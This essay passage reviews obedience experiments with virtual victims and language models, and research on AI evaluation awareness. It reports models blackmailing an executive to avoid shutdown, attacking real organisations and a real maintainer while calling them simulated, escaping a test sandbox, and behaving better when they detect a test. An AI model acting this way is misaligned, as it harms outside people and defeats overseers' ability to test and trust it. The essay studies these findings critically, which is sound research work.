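The result would show whether people who spare a virtual victim also tend to spare a real one when they could earn money by hurting the victim. Testing whether they would defy an experimenter would require a follow-up version with orders instead of money. The researchers could stop at a low voltage, as Burger did, but they would then miss people who refuse only when the victim seems to be in serious danger.

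### When realism becomes harmful

If virtual reality were so convincing that people responded to it exactly as they would to a real event, their virtual behaviour would predict their real behaviour. The philosophers Erick Ramirez and Scott LaBarge argued in 2018 that such an experiment would still face the ethical objection to Milgram's original. People can treat a virtual scene as real when it shows events from their own point of view and follows the rules of the ordinary world closely enough. If it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, Ramirez and LaBarge argue, it is also wrong to put them through a virtual version that they would treat as real.

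This creates a dilemma for obedience research. If participants respond to the virtual Learner as they would to a real man, the session may be as distressing as Milgram's, which Slater and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2006 for scenes indistinguishable from reality. If they respond differently, it is unclear why their behaviour should help predict how they would treat a real man.

Participants in the existing virtual experiments know that the victim is fictional, which gives them protections that Milgram's Teachers lacked. They can consent to what will actually happen, and they never believe that they may have killed someone. A session can therefore be upsetting without being as harmful as the event it imitates.

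Contrary to the dilemma's other assumption, an experience can be informative without being fully convincing. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' staged version, people who knew that the shocks were imaginary made, on average, much the same choices as people who believed they were real. A virtual session might likewise show how a victim's closeness or protests affect people without convincing anyone that the victim is real. Knowing that the victim is fictional protects participants, but it also makes it harder to predict what any one of them would do, since people may differ in how much their behaviour depends on believing that someone is suffering.

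People can be harmed by a virtual scene even when they know it is unreal. In Barcelona, men who relived the harassment as one of the group may have become more willing to hurt a woman, although they knew the woman in the bar was a computer character. Neyret and colleagues concluded that researchers should take precautions against bad outcomes even when these seem unlikely. An ethics committee therefore has to consider what participants might learn to do in a virtual scene, as well as how real it will feel to them.

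## Obedience experiments run on language models

A language model is a computer program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by adding one likely word after another. Developers turn one into an assistant such as ChatGPT by training it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Researchers have used Milgram's scenario with language models in two ways. In a simulation, the model writes about a human participant, and the researchers compare the result with what people did. In a participation experiment, the model is the Teacher and chooses whether to press the button. A simulated Teacher who gives every shock is a prediction about people and doesn't show what the model would do in that role. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *PAVE* (2026), a paper on simulated societies, describes the best-known simulation as one in which models "administered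 escalating shocks to a stranger".

### Simulating Milgram's participants

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated Milgram's obedience experiment with text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI released before ChatGPT. They invented 100 participants by pairing each of 50 surnames with both "Mr." and "Ms."

For each participant, a program started a text record describing the study at Yale, the draw for roles and the shock machine. At every step, it added the voltage and the Learner's answer, followed by the participant's name, and the model completed the sentence. The program then used the model to determine from that sentence whether the participant had ended the experiment and whether he or she had given the shock. If the participant hesitated, the program followed Milgram's rules for the four prods, and the model wrote again after each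 one. The record kept growing, so each new sentence depended on everything before it.

In the simulation, 75 of the 100 participants gave every shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. Of the 25 who stopped, 23 stopped after the 20th shock (300 volts), when the Learner pounds on the wall. Milgram's Teachers also began to refuse at that point.

The match is less impressive if the model's training data included accounts of Milgram's experiments, which Aher and colleagues consider almost certain. In one record, the program stated that the Learner was making no audible noise, and the model then wrote that Mr. Lopez was uncomfortable with "the learner's screams of pain". The Learner screams only in Milgram's later versions, so the model may have drawn on accounts of those, though screams would fit any story about electric shocks.

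To reduce this problem, Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario about keeping sleepy drivers awake. Whenever the driver drove dangerously, the participant had to press a button that briefly submerged the driver in water. After 20 submersions she pulled over and honked her horn, and after two more she fell silent. Again, 75 of the 100 simulated participants continued to the end.

The model was therefore not just repeating a text about electric shocks. But the new story keeps Milgram's plot, with a scientist who gives orders and a victim who first resists after the 20th punishment. Nobody has run this version on people, so there is no human result to compare with the 75%.

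### Giving the simulated Teacher a personality

In *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues repeated the simulation with three later models, told each one what kind of person the Teacher was, and ran 50 sessions for each personality. The table gives the average level at which a session ended. Some averages exceed 30, apparently because steps with a correct answer also count as levels.

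| Model | No personality given | Least agreeable Teacher | Most agreeable Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

GPT-4o's most agreeable Teachers also disobeyed more often along the way, about 1.1 times per level, compared with 0.3 for the least agreeable.

People showed the opposite pattern in an obedience experiment that Zakazov and colleagues cite, where more agreeable participants gave stronger shocks. More conscientious participants also gave stronger shocks, but conscientiousness made no significant difference in the simulations. The models seem to have taken "agreeable" to mean "good", and their agreeable Teachers often apologised to the Learner. A real agreeable person may be just as anxious to please the experimenter.

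All three models had given the expected answers on a personality questionnaire, so the questionnaire poorly predicted how they would make the character behave. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) similarly gives counterexamples to the claim that Centaur, a model built to predict human behaviour, can predict it in any experiment that can be described in words.

The agreeableness result held when the introduction was reworded, but it varied between versions of the same model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was less likely to write violent acts than the May version, and it responded more strongly to the "most agreeable" prompt.

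Zakazov and colleagues argue that the model's familiarity with Milgram's experiment is not a concern, because they asked what "The Teacher" would do and not what the model thought was right. This is unconvincing, since the names "The Experimenter", "The Teacher" and "The Learner" make the experiment easier to recognise than names like Mr. Lopez do.

A model can also refuse to write the story. GPT-4o produced nine safety refusals in the sessions with no personality, and the other two models produced none. The researchers dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept apologising that it could not pretend. Their results therefore come only from models that wrote the story, which would seriously bias a study of the models' own obedience.

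### The model as the Teacher

Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, gave 11 models the role of Teacher. A program supplied prewritten lines for the experimenter and the Learner. The shock machine had 12 buttons, and the model had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE" but could then add comments. If it refused, the experimenter insisted, up to five times over the whole session.

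The researchers varied whether the program deleted the model's comments from the record and left only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE", whether the experimenter's last prod was a threat to shut the model down, and whether the program made every second press itself and recorded it as the model's own. This gave eight conditions, with 30 sessions per model in each.

The middle columns of the table show the condition closest to Milgram's, with comments kept, no threat and no forced presses. The last column shows the same condition, except that the program deleted the comments.

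| Model | Average button at first refusal | Sessions with the final shock, out of 30 | The same, with comments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 8.9 | 28 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 9.7 | 15 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.8 | 1 | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.9 | 0 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
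| GLM-4.5-Air | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's title overstates how obedient the models were. In the condition closest to Milgram's, they gave the final shock in 65 of 330 sessions, or 20%, and three models account for 63 of those 65. Across all eight conditions, they gave it in 30% of sessions. Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the last button, but this is true only if each model is judged by its most obedient session.

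They also conclude that models, like Milgram's participants, give in to pressure while expressing distress. They have not yet measured how much distress the models expressed, and, judging by their own figures, giving in seems to have been uncommon in this condition. Gemma completed 15 sessions without refusing, and in the other 15 it refused and kept refusing through all five prods. The eight models that almost never finished gave, on average, less than one more shock after their first refusal. Only LFM2 regularly objected and then continued, and it needed about two prods in each session it finished.

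Other kinds of pressure may work better. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues found that classic persuasion techniques raised compliance in three newer models.

Deleting the comments had a large effect on some models. DeepSeek V3 went from no final shocks to 18 with the same orders and Learner. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern is in front of them, and a column of "PRESSED" is a very simple pattern. The deleted comments may also have contained the model's earlier doubts, which would have given it a reason to stop. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose a test that also deletes the record of past presses, which could separate these explanations.

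The effect of the forced presses is harder to interpret. They raised the number of sessions with a final shock from 65 to 101, possibly because a model is more likely to continue when it appears to have pressed the button already. But a model that controls only every second press also has half as many chances to refuse. The shutdown threat made little difference, with a final shock in 61 sessions compared with 65.

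The experiment may also have undercounted refusals. Nearly 40% of the replies from the two gpt-oss models did not follow the required format. The program discarded these replies and asked again, and sometimes the model then pressed the button. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of the discarded replies were refusals, though they have not confirmed it. Milgram never disregarded a Teacher's refusal because of how it was worded.

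### A much higher rate in Haifa

Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa describes a very different result in Calcalistech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team told two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi that a real student was in the next room, and 79% of the 80 sessions ended at 450 volts.

If a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. It was then closer to simulating a participant than to being one, and Milgram's participants are famous for obeying. This instruction could explain part of the gap between 79% and the 20% that Pihlakas and Dagohoy found. The choice of models probably matters too, but it may not explain the rest of the gap. If the Haifa team ran each model 20 times, Kimi must have reached 450 volts at least three times, whereas Kimi K2.5 never gave the final shock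 in 240 sessions for Pihlakas and Dagohoy, though the two teams may have used different versions of Kimi.

After the experiment, the models rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes from this that they knew they were doing wrong. But a model needs only general knowledge to rank shocks by severity, so the ratings do not show that it treated the Learner as a real person while pressing the button.

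### What a model's choice could mean

For a language model, the victim consists entirely of text, and a sentence reporting that a man is in pain looks much the same in a real emergency as in a short story. A model that gives every shock may therefore be continuing a piece of fiction. The Haifa team told its models that the Learner was real, so in that respect their position was closer to that of Milgram's Teachers than to that of the volunteers in the Cave. This does not establish that the models treated the Learner as real.

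A refusal is equally ambiguous. The model's developers may have trained it to turn down any request that mentions hurting someone, or it may be writing the ending that admirers of Milgram's defiant Teachers would want. It could also have a general tendency to stop when its actions cause harm, and only this last explanation would help predict what it does in unfamiliar situations. Safety training might have produced such a tendency, so it matters how far the refusals extend beyond the requests used in training.

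One useful control is to ask for the last shock first. If a model refuses to press button 12 when asked outright but presses it after 11 smaller steps, it has learned to refuse an obviously harmful request but can still be led to the same act gradually. Where developers have released versions of a model from before and after its safety training, testing both would show how much the training contributes.

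The driver scenario shows that changing the names and the machine is not enough to test for familiarity with Milgram. A better test would keep the famous details but make continuing the right choice. For example, the Learner could be a patient who needs the shocks as treatment and asks the Teacher to continue. A model would probably still refuse if it were merely completing Milgram's story, but it should continue if it were weighing the harm. Researchers could also ask the model whether it recognised the experiment, but only afterwards, because the question would reveal the connection.

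The experiments also need a harmless version, in which the same experimenter uses the same prods but the button only turns on a lamp. If a model stops just as early in this version, its refusals have little to do with the victim.

The wording of the instructions also needs testing. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of sessions under the ordinary instructions, but in 16.7% when the instructions called the situation a game. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since nobody gets hurt in a game. The percentages are consistent with five attacks in six sessions under the ordinary instructions and one in six under the game instructions. If so, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

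Experiments can vary authority separately from harm. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that models were more likely to comply with an unsafe request when they had the lower-status role in the conversation, although some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a similar design for peer influence, in which seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked alongside a peer that cheated, behaved honestly or stayed silent. An obedience experiment could use the same three kinds of peer, since Milgram's Teachers also behaved differently when they saw others refuse.

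None of these controls can establish a general tendency from a single scenario. Researchers would need to give the same models several unrelated tasks and check whether those that withdraw early from Milgram's experiment also refuse elsewhere. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* tested 20 models on harmful medical orders without using Milgram's script, which makes it one suitable comparison. The answer would still be rough, because with 20 models a correlation between the two sets of refusals would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

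## When a language model recognises that a scenario is invented

Participants in the virtual experiments knew the Learner was unreal because the researchers told them, but a language model in a safety test often gets no such warning. The test presents a company, its staff and their emails as if they existed, and the model, like Milgram's Teachers, may or may not work out that the scenario is invented.

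Developers invent these scenes for much the same reason that researchers built a virtual Learner. Without them, testing whether a model would blackmail someone would require giving it a real person's secrets. An invented company also lets developers create a crisis that rarely comes up in ordinary use, repeat it hundreds of times and change one detail at a time.

The drawback is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test may act differently from how it would in deployment, when real customers use it for ordinary purposes. Saying that a model "believes" a scene is real is shorthand here for saying that it treats the scene as real in its text or internal activity.

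### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as the first systematic measurement. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

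Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored the company's other tested models. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not show that models improved.

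Li and colleagues also found that the score depends partly on which model wrote the real conversations. Every model they compared was most inclined to judge conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be real use, and the writer accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Models that appear to recognise a test may therefore be responding partly to writing style.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object to calling this awareness. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors, and a model that can classify somebody else's transcript may likewise not apply the distinction to its own situation. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

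Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for remarks that the task looks like a test. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus suggested that an odd passage had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Such remarks had become common by the time Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues cite that model's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests), in which the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

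In 2026 the remarks began to interfere with the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card which reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a new model because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

If a model doesn't remark that a scenario is invented, this proves little about whether it has noticed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers can see only part of most models' reasoning.

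Published rates of stated awareness also depend on how replies are scored, so they mean little without the scoring instructions. Heidari and colleagues gave six openly available models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had another model score the replies for signs of awareness. On a scale from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored zero. When the researchers rescored the same replies on a scale from 0 to 100, the share scoring above zero rose from about 3–6% to 57–67% for the fully trained Olmo models.

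Internal activity gives researchers something to examine even when the model writes nothing about a test. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts that matched except that one suggested real use and the other a test. They subtracted the activations for each test prompt from those for its partner and averaged the differences:

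v = average of (activations for real use − activations for a test)

The result is a direction, v. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along v, a method called a linear probe. Higher scores meant that the prompt looked more like real use. In all six models, the probe at the best layer separated tests from real conversations with a score above 0.7 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. But it barely predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

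A probe can also respond to a prompt's format rather than to the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that standard probes labelled more than 94% of real-use prompts as tests when those prompts were formatted like a benchmark. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context did learn the difference, so the signal is not wholly an artefact of format. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which some probes are trained on the model's activity immediately before it writes that it is in a test.

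### The blackmail study

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reports the best-known case of a model acting very differently when it said a scenario was real than when it said it was invented. The researchers had models act as an email assistant at an invented company. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could threaten to expose.

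Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The model may behave better because it thinks someone is checking, but this comparison can't establish that, since nobody assigned the beliefs at random. Something the model wrote earlier in a run could have led to both its statement and its action. For example, if it had dwelt on the executive's suffering, it might have been more likely both to question the story and not to blackmail him.

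The difference is also the reverse of the one in Barcelona, where the men who found the scene less real gave more shocks. This may be because "this isn't real" can mean two things.

### "Nobody can be hurt" and "I am being judged"

A model that recognises a scene as invented could become less restrained because it concludes that nobody can be hurt, or more restrained because it concludes that somebody may be judging its conduct. People in the Cave could have had both thoughts too, since they knew that the Learner was unreal and that researchers were watching them.

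Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguish awareness of a simulation from awareness of an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as people intend (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). A model that misbehaves because it thinks the scene is simulated may look more dangerous than it is, while one that behaves well because it has spotted a test of its conduct may look safer than it is.

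*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to change what models believed about being judged. The models drove tractors in a text-based farming game. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it using no extra fuel or go round it, usually using two units. The standard briefing told the model to act as though the shift were real. It also said that the team's score depended on crops, teamwork and "morality", but did not mention animals. The table shows how often two models drove over an animal under three briefings, with 30 shifts for each.

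| Briefing | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| States that this is an evaluation and that someone is recording the model's actions | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| States that the treatment of animals counts towards the score | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Announcing an evaluation nearly halved the rate for Sonnet 5 (p = 0.009), while the small change for Haiku 4.5 could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Even the standard briefing mentioned scores, so the comparison probably understates how differently a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being judged. The last row is less relevant than it looks, because a model that spares animals after learning that they count towards the score may only be following the scoring rule.

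Many of the models called the shift a game or a simulation in their reasoning, but this did not predict how they treated the animals. DeepSeek V3.1 once argued that driving over an animal was acceptable because it was a game, yet it drove over the animal in only 2.4% of encounters. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote of treating "the simulated livestock with respect" but drove over the animal in 38.7% of encounters.

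Järviniemi and colleagues changed the other belief, about whether a real person could be hurt. They were investigating an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was being tested on its hacking skills. The model attacked the project of a real software maintainer, whom it described as simulated. The researchers restarted the model from a summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. This time they simulated every response from the outside world, so the model could do no damage.

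After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but adding the instruction clearly reduced attacks far more than adding facts did.

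Of the seven models in this experiment, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would suffer. A model's answer to a direct question may not match what it treats as true in the middle of a task, much as a Teacher's answer in an interview may not match what he thought at the switch, so these results don't show that believing in the victim makes no difference. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

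In a larger evaluation, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They recorded how often each model attempted the last stage of an attack on an outsider, and how often its reasoning contained a statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted the last stage | Stated that the responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
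| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Mythos 5 attacked about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra, although it rarely stated that the responses were fabricated. If recognising a simulation were the main cause of bad behaviour, GPT-6 Astra should have attacked most often. But the models differ in many other ways, so the table cannot show what GPT-6 Astra would have done if it had taken the scene for real.

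A low attack rate is not always a sign of restraint either. When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task.

Neither team varied both beliefs in the same experiment. Researchers could do so with four versions of one scenario, each telling the model whether the victim is real or simulated and whether anyone will grade its conduct. If the model's restraint depends on the victim, what it is told about the victim should affect its conduct even when nobody is grading. If its restraint depends on being graded, it should treat even a simulated victim well when graded and even a real one badly when not. The researchers would also need to check that the model believed what they told it, since a model that suspected a test would expect to be told that nobody was watching.

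### Changing beliefs from the inside

Researchers can avoid the problem of an unconvincing prompt by altering a model's activations while it runs. This technique, steering, adds or subtracts a direction such as the one a probe finds. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering against evaluation awareness made the model more likely to misbehave in some scenes designed to tempt it. Li and colleagues cite similar work in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, where altering such directions changed safety-relevant behaviour. These results are stronger evidence than the blackmail rates because the researchers changed the model's internal state themselves.

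Results for open models are weaker. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models towards the test side of the probe. On their scale from 0 to 3, the average score for stated awareness rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, but by only about 0.7 and 0.2 in the two Olmo models. They measured what the models wrote about tests, not whether the models behaved better. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes adding a similar direction at a single layer in three models. This changed the study's measure of behaviour by at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, possibly because a change at one layer is too weak.

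Experiments on stated awareness also give conflicting results. Heidari and colleagues cite one in which remarks about a test increased refusals by the model Kimi K2.5, and another in which inserting such remarks into the reasoning of open models had little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from being inclined to act on it, which may explain some of the conflict. It cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests, so a model can evidently recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

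### How one rate can hide several

Suppose that a model believes the scenario is real in a share *q* of its runs. The rate of harmful behaviour that a test records is then

observed rate = *q* × rate if believed real + (1 − *q*) × rate if believed invented

The tester sees only the overall rate of harm. If that rate is 20% and the model believes half of its runs are real, it might cause harm in 40% of the runs it believes and none of the others, in 20% of both, or in none of the runs it believes and 40% of those it takes for fiction. The table shows how little the tester can learn from an observed rate of 20% as the model believes fewer of its runs.

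| Share of runs believed real | Lowest possible rate in those runs | Highest possible rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |

The observed rate can also fall while the model stays just as dangerous. If belief caused the difference between Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates of 55% and 7%, and the model believed 90% of its runs were real, the observed rate across all runs would be about 50%. If it believed only 10% were real, the observed rate would be about 12%.

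Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer Claude models are better behaved or just better at spotting the test. Those models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much quicker to suspect an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards.

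A model can also mistake real people for invented ones, so even a perfect estimate of how often it misbehaves when it believes a scenario is real would not give its rate in deployment. If Opus 4 mistook a fifth of real situations for tests, its real-world blackmail rate would be about 45% rather than 55%. The same mistake would make real harm more common in a model that becomes less careful when it thinks nobody can be hurt.

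The formula treats belief as all-or-nothing, which is too simple. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model often called a service real in one part of a transcript and simulated in another. In the Cave, by contrast, *q* was zero for every participant.

### Is it only role-play?

Summerfield and colleagues doubt that scenes like the one in the blackmail study reveal much about a model's inclinations. They compare models to actors, whose behaviour on stage does not predict their behaviour off it. A model given the role of a cornered assistant with a secret and a deadline may just be continuing the story. They point out that the blackmail researchers acknowledged closing off other ways for the model to reach its goal and putting it under strong pressure.

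They also think that the menacing story accounts for much of the alarm over such results. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, may waver between the two. In their view, a model that wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down could be doing the same thing, but people cite only the shutdown result as a threat to humanity. They recommend proper control conditions, and the dessert version would be easy to run.

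This is a good argument against reading a blackmail rate as a forecast. It is a weaker reason not to worry, because a model's output can be connected to real email accounts and computers. If the model sends a threat, the person who receives it is just as badly off if the model was playing a part. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the scene as simulated. They note that some models also produce such statements in deployment.

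The actor comparison also assumes that the performer can tell the performance from reality. An actor would normally stop on discovering that a prop knife was real. Several incidents in 2026 tested whether models do the same.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) groups these runs into three incidents. In all six runs, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

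The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Four of the runs were by Claude Opus 4.7, all against the same company. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop. In two of them, it then reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It later dismissed this concern, partly because it treated the 2026 date shown on the systems as proof that the scenario was staged. It then published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model also treated its target as simulated for most of its run, but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

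Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had arguably reasonable grounds for thinking that everything was simulated. This defence is fair for the early part of each run, because the prompt described everything as simulated and included an instruction to break into something. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real.

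The institute's investigation of its own incident is more critical of Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used them most. For example, it treated instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's files as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the scenario was a simulation, which would make the attack acceptable, and Mythos 5 reached that conclusion more often as the task went on.

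Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, though they acknowledge that they don't know enough about the training to establish the cause. The cause is also uncertain for the men in Barcelona, who may have decided that the scene was unreal because they had kept giving shocks. Such reasoning is also a problem for the mixture formula, because if a model is more likely to call its target simulated when it has a reason to attack, the share of runs in which it believes the scenario is real will be lowest in the situations that matter most.

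In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, by contrast, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A model that has to break out of a test has less reason to treat what it finds outside as part of the test.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to how often a model would attack a real target if it could, because most of the runs presumably never reached one. All six also began with an instruction to break into a computer, so they are weak evidence of how an assistant would behave while answering someone's email.

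### Where the comparison with people fails

When a model writes that it is troubled, researchers have nothing like the sweat and heart-rate readings of 2006 to check this against. The probes described above detect whether a prompt looks like a test, not whether the model is distressed. A reluctant model and a model playing a reluctant character may produce identical text.

Models are much easier to study in another respect. Researchers cannot return a Teacher to the moment before the tenth shock, erase his memory of what followed and tell him that the Learner is real, but Järviniemi and colleagues did roughly this to Mythos 5 many times. It is therefore fairly practical to test the same model with both a real and an invented victim, provided that the model accepts the information in the prompt.

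Many runs of one model are not a sample of many individuals. Thirty shifts by Claude Sonnet 5 can give a precise rate for that model with that briefing, but a small change to either may change the rate. Brazilek and colleagues found that four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%.
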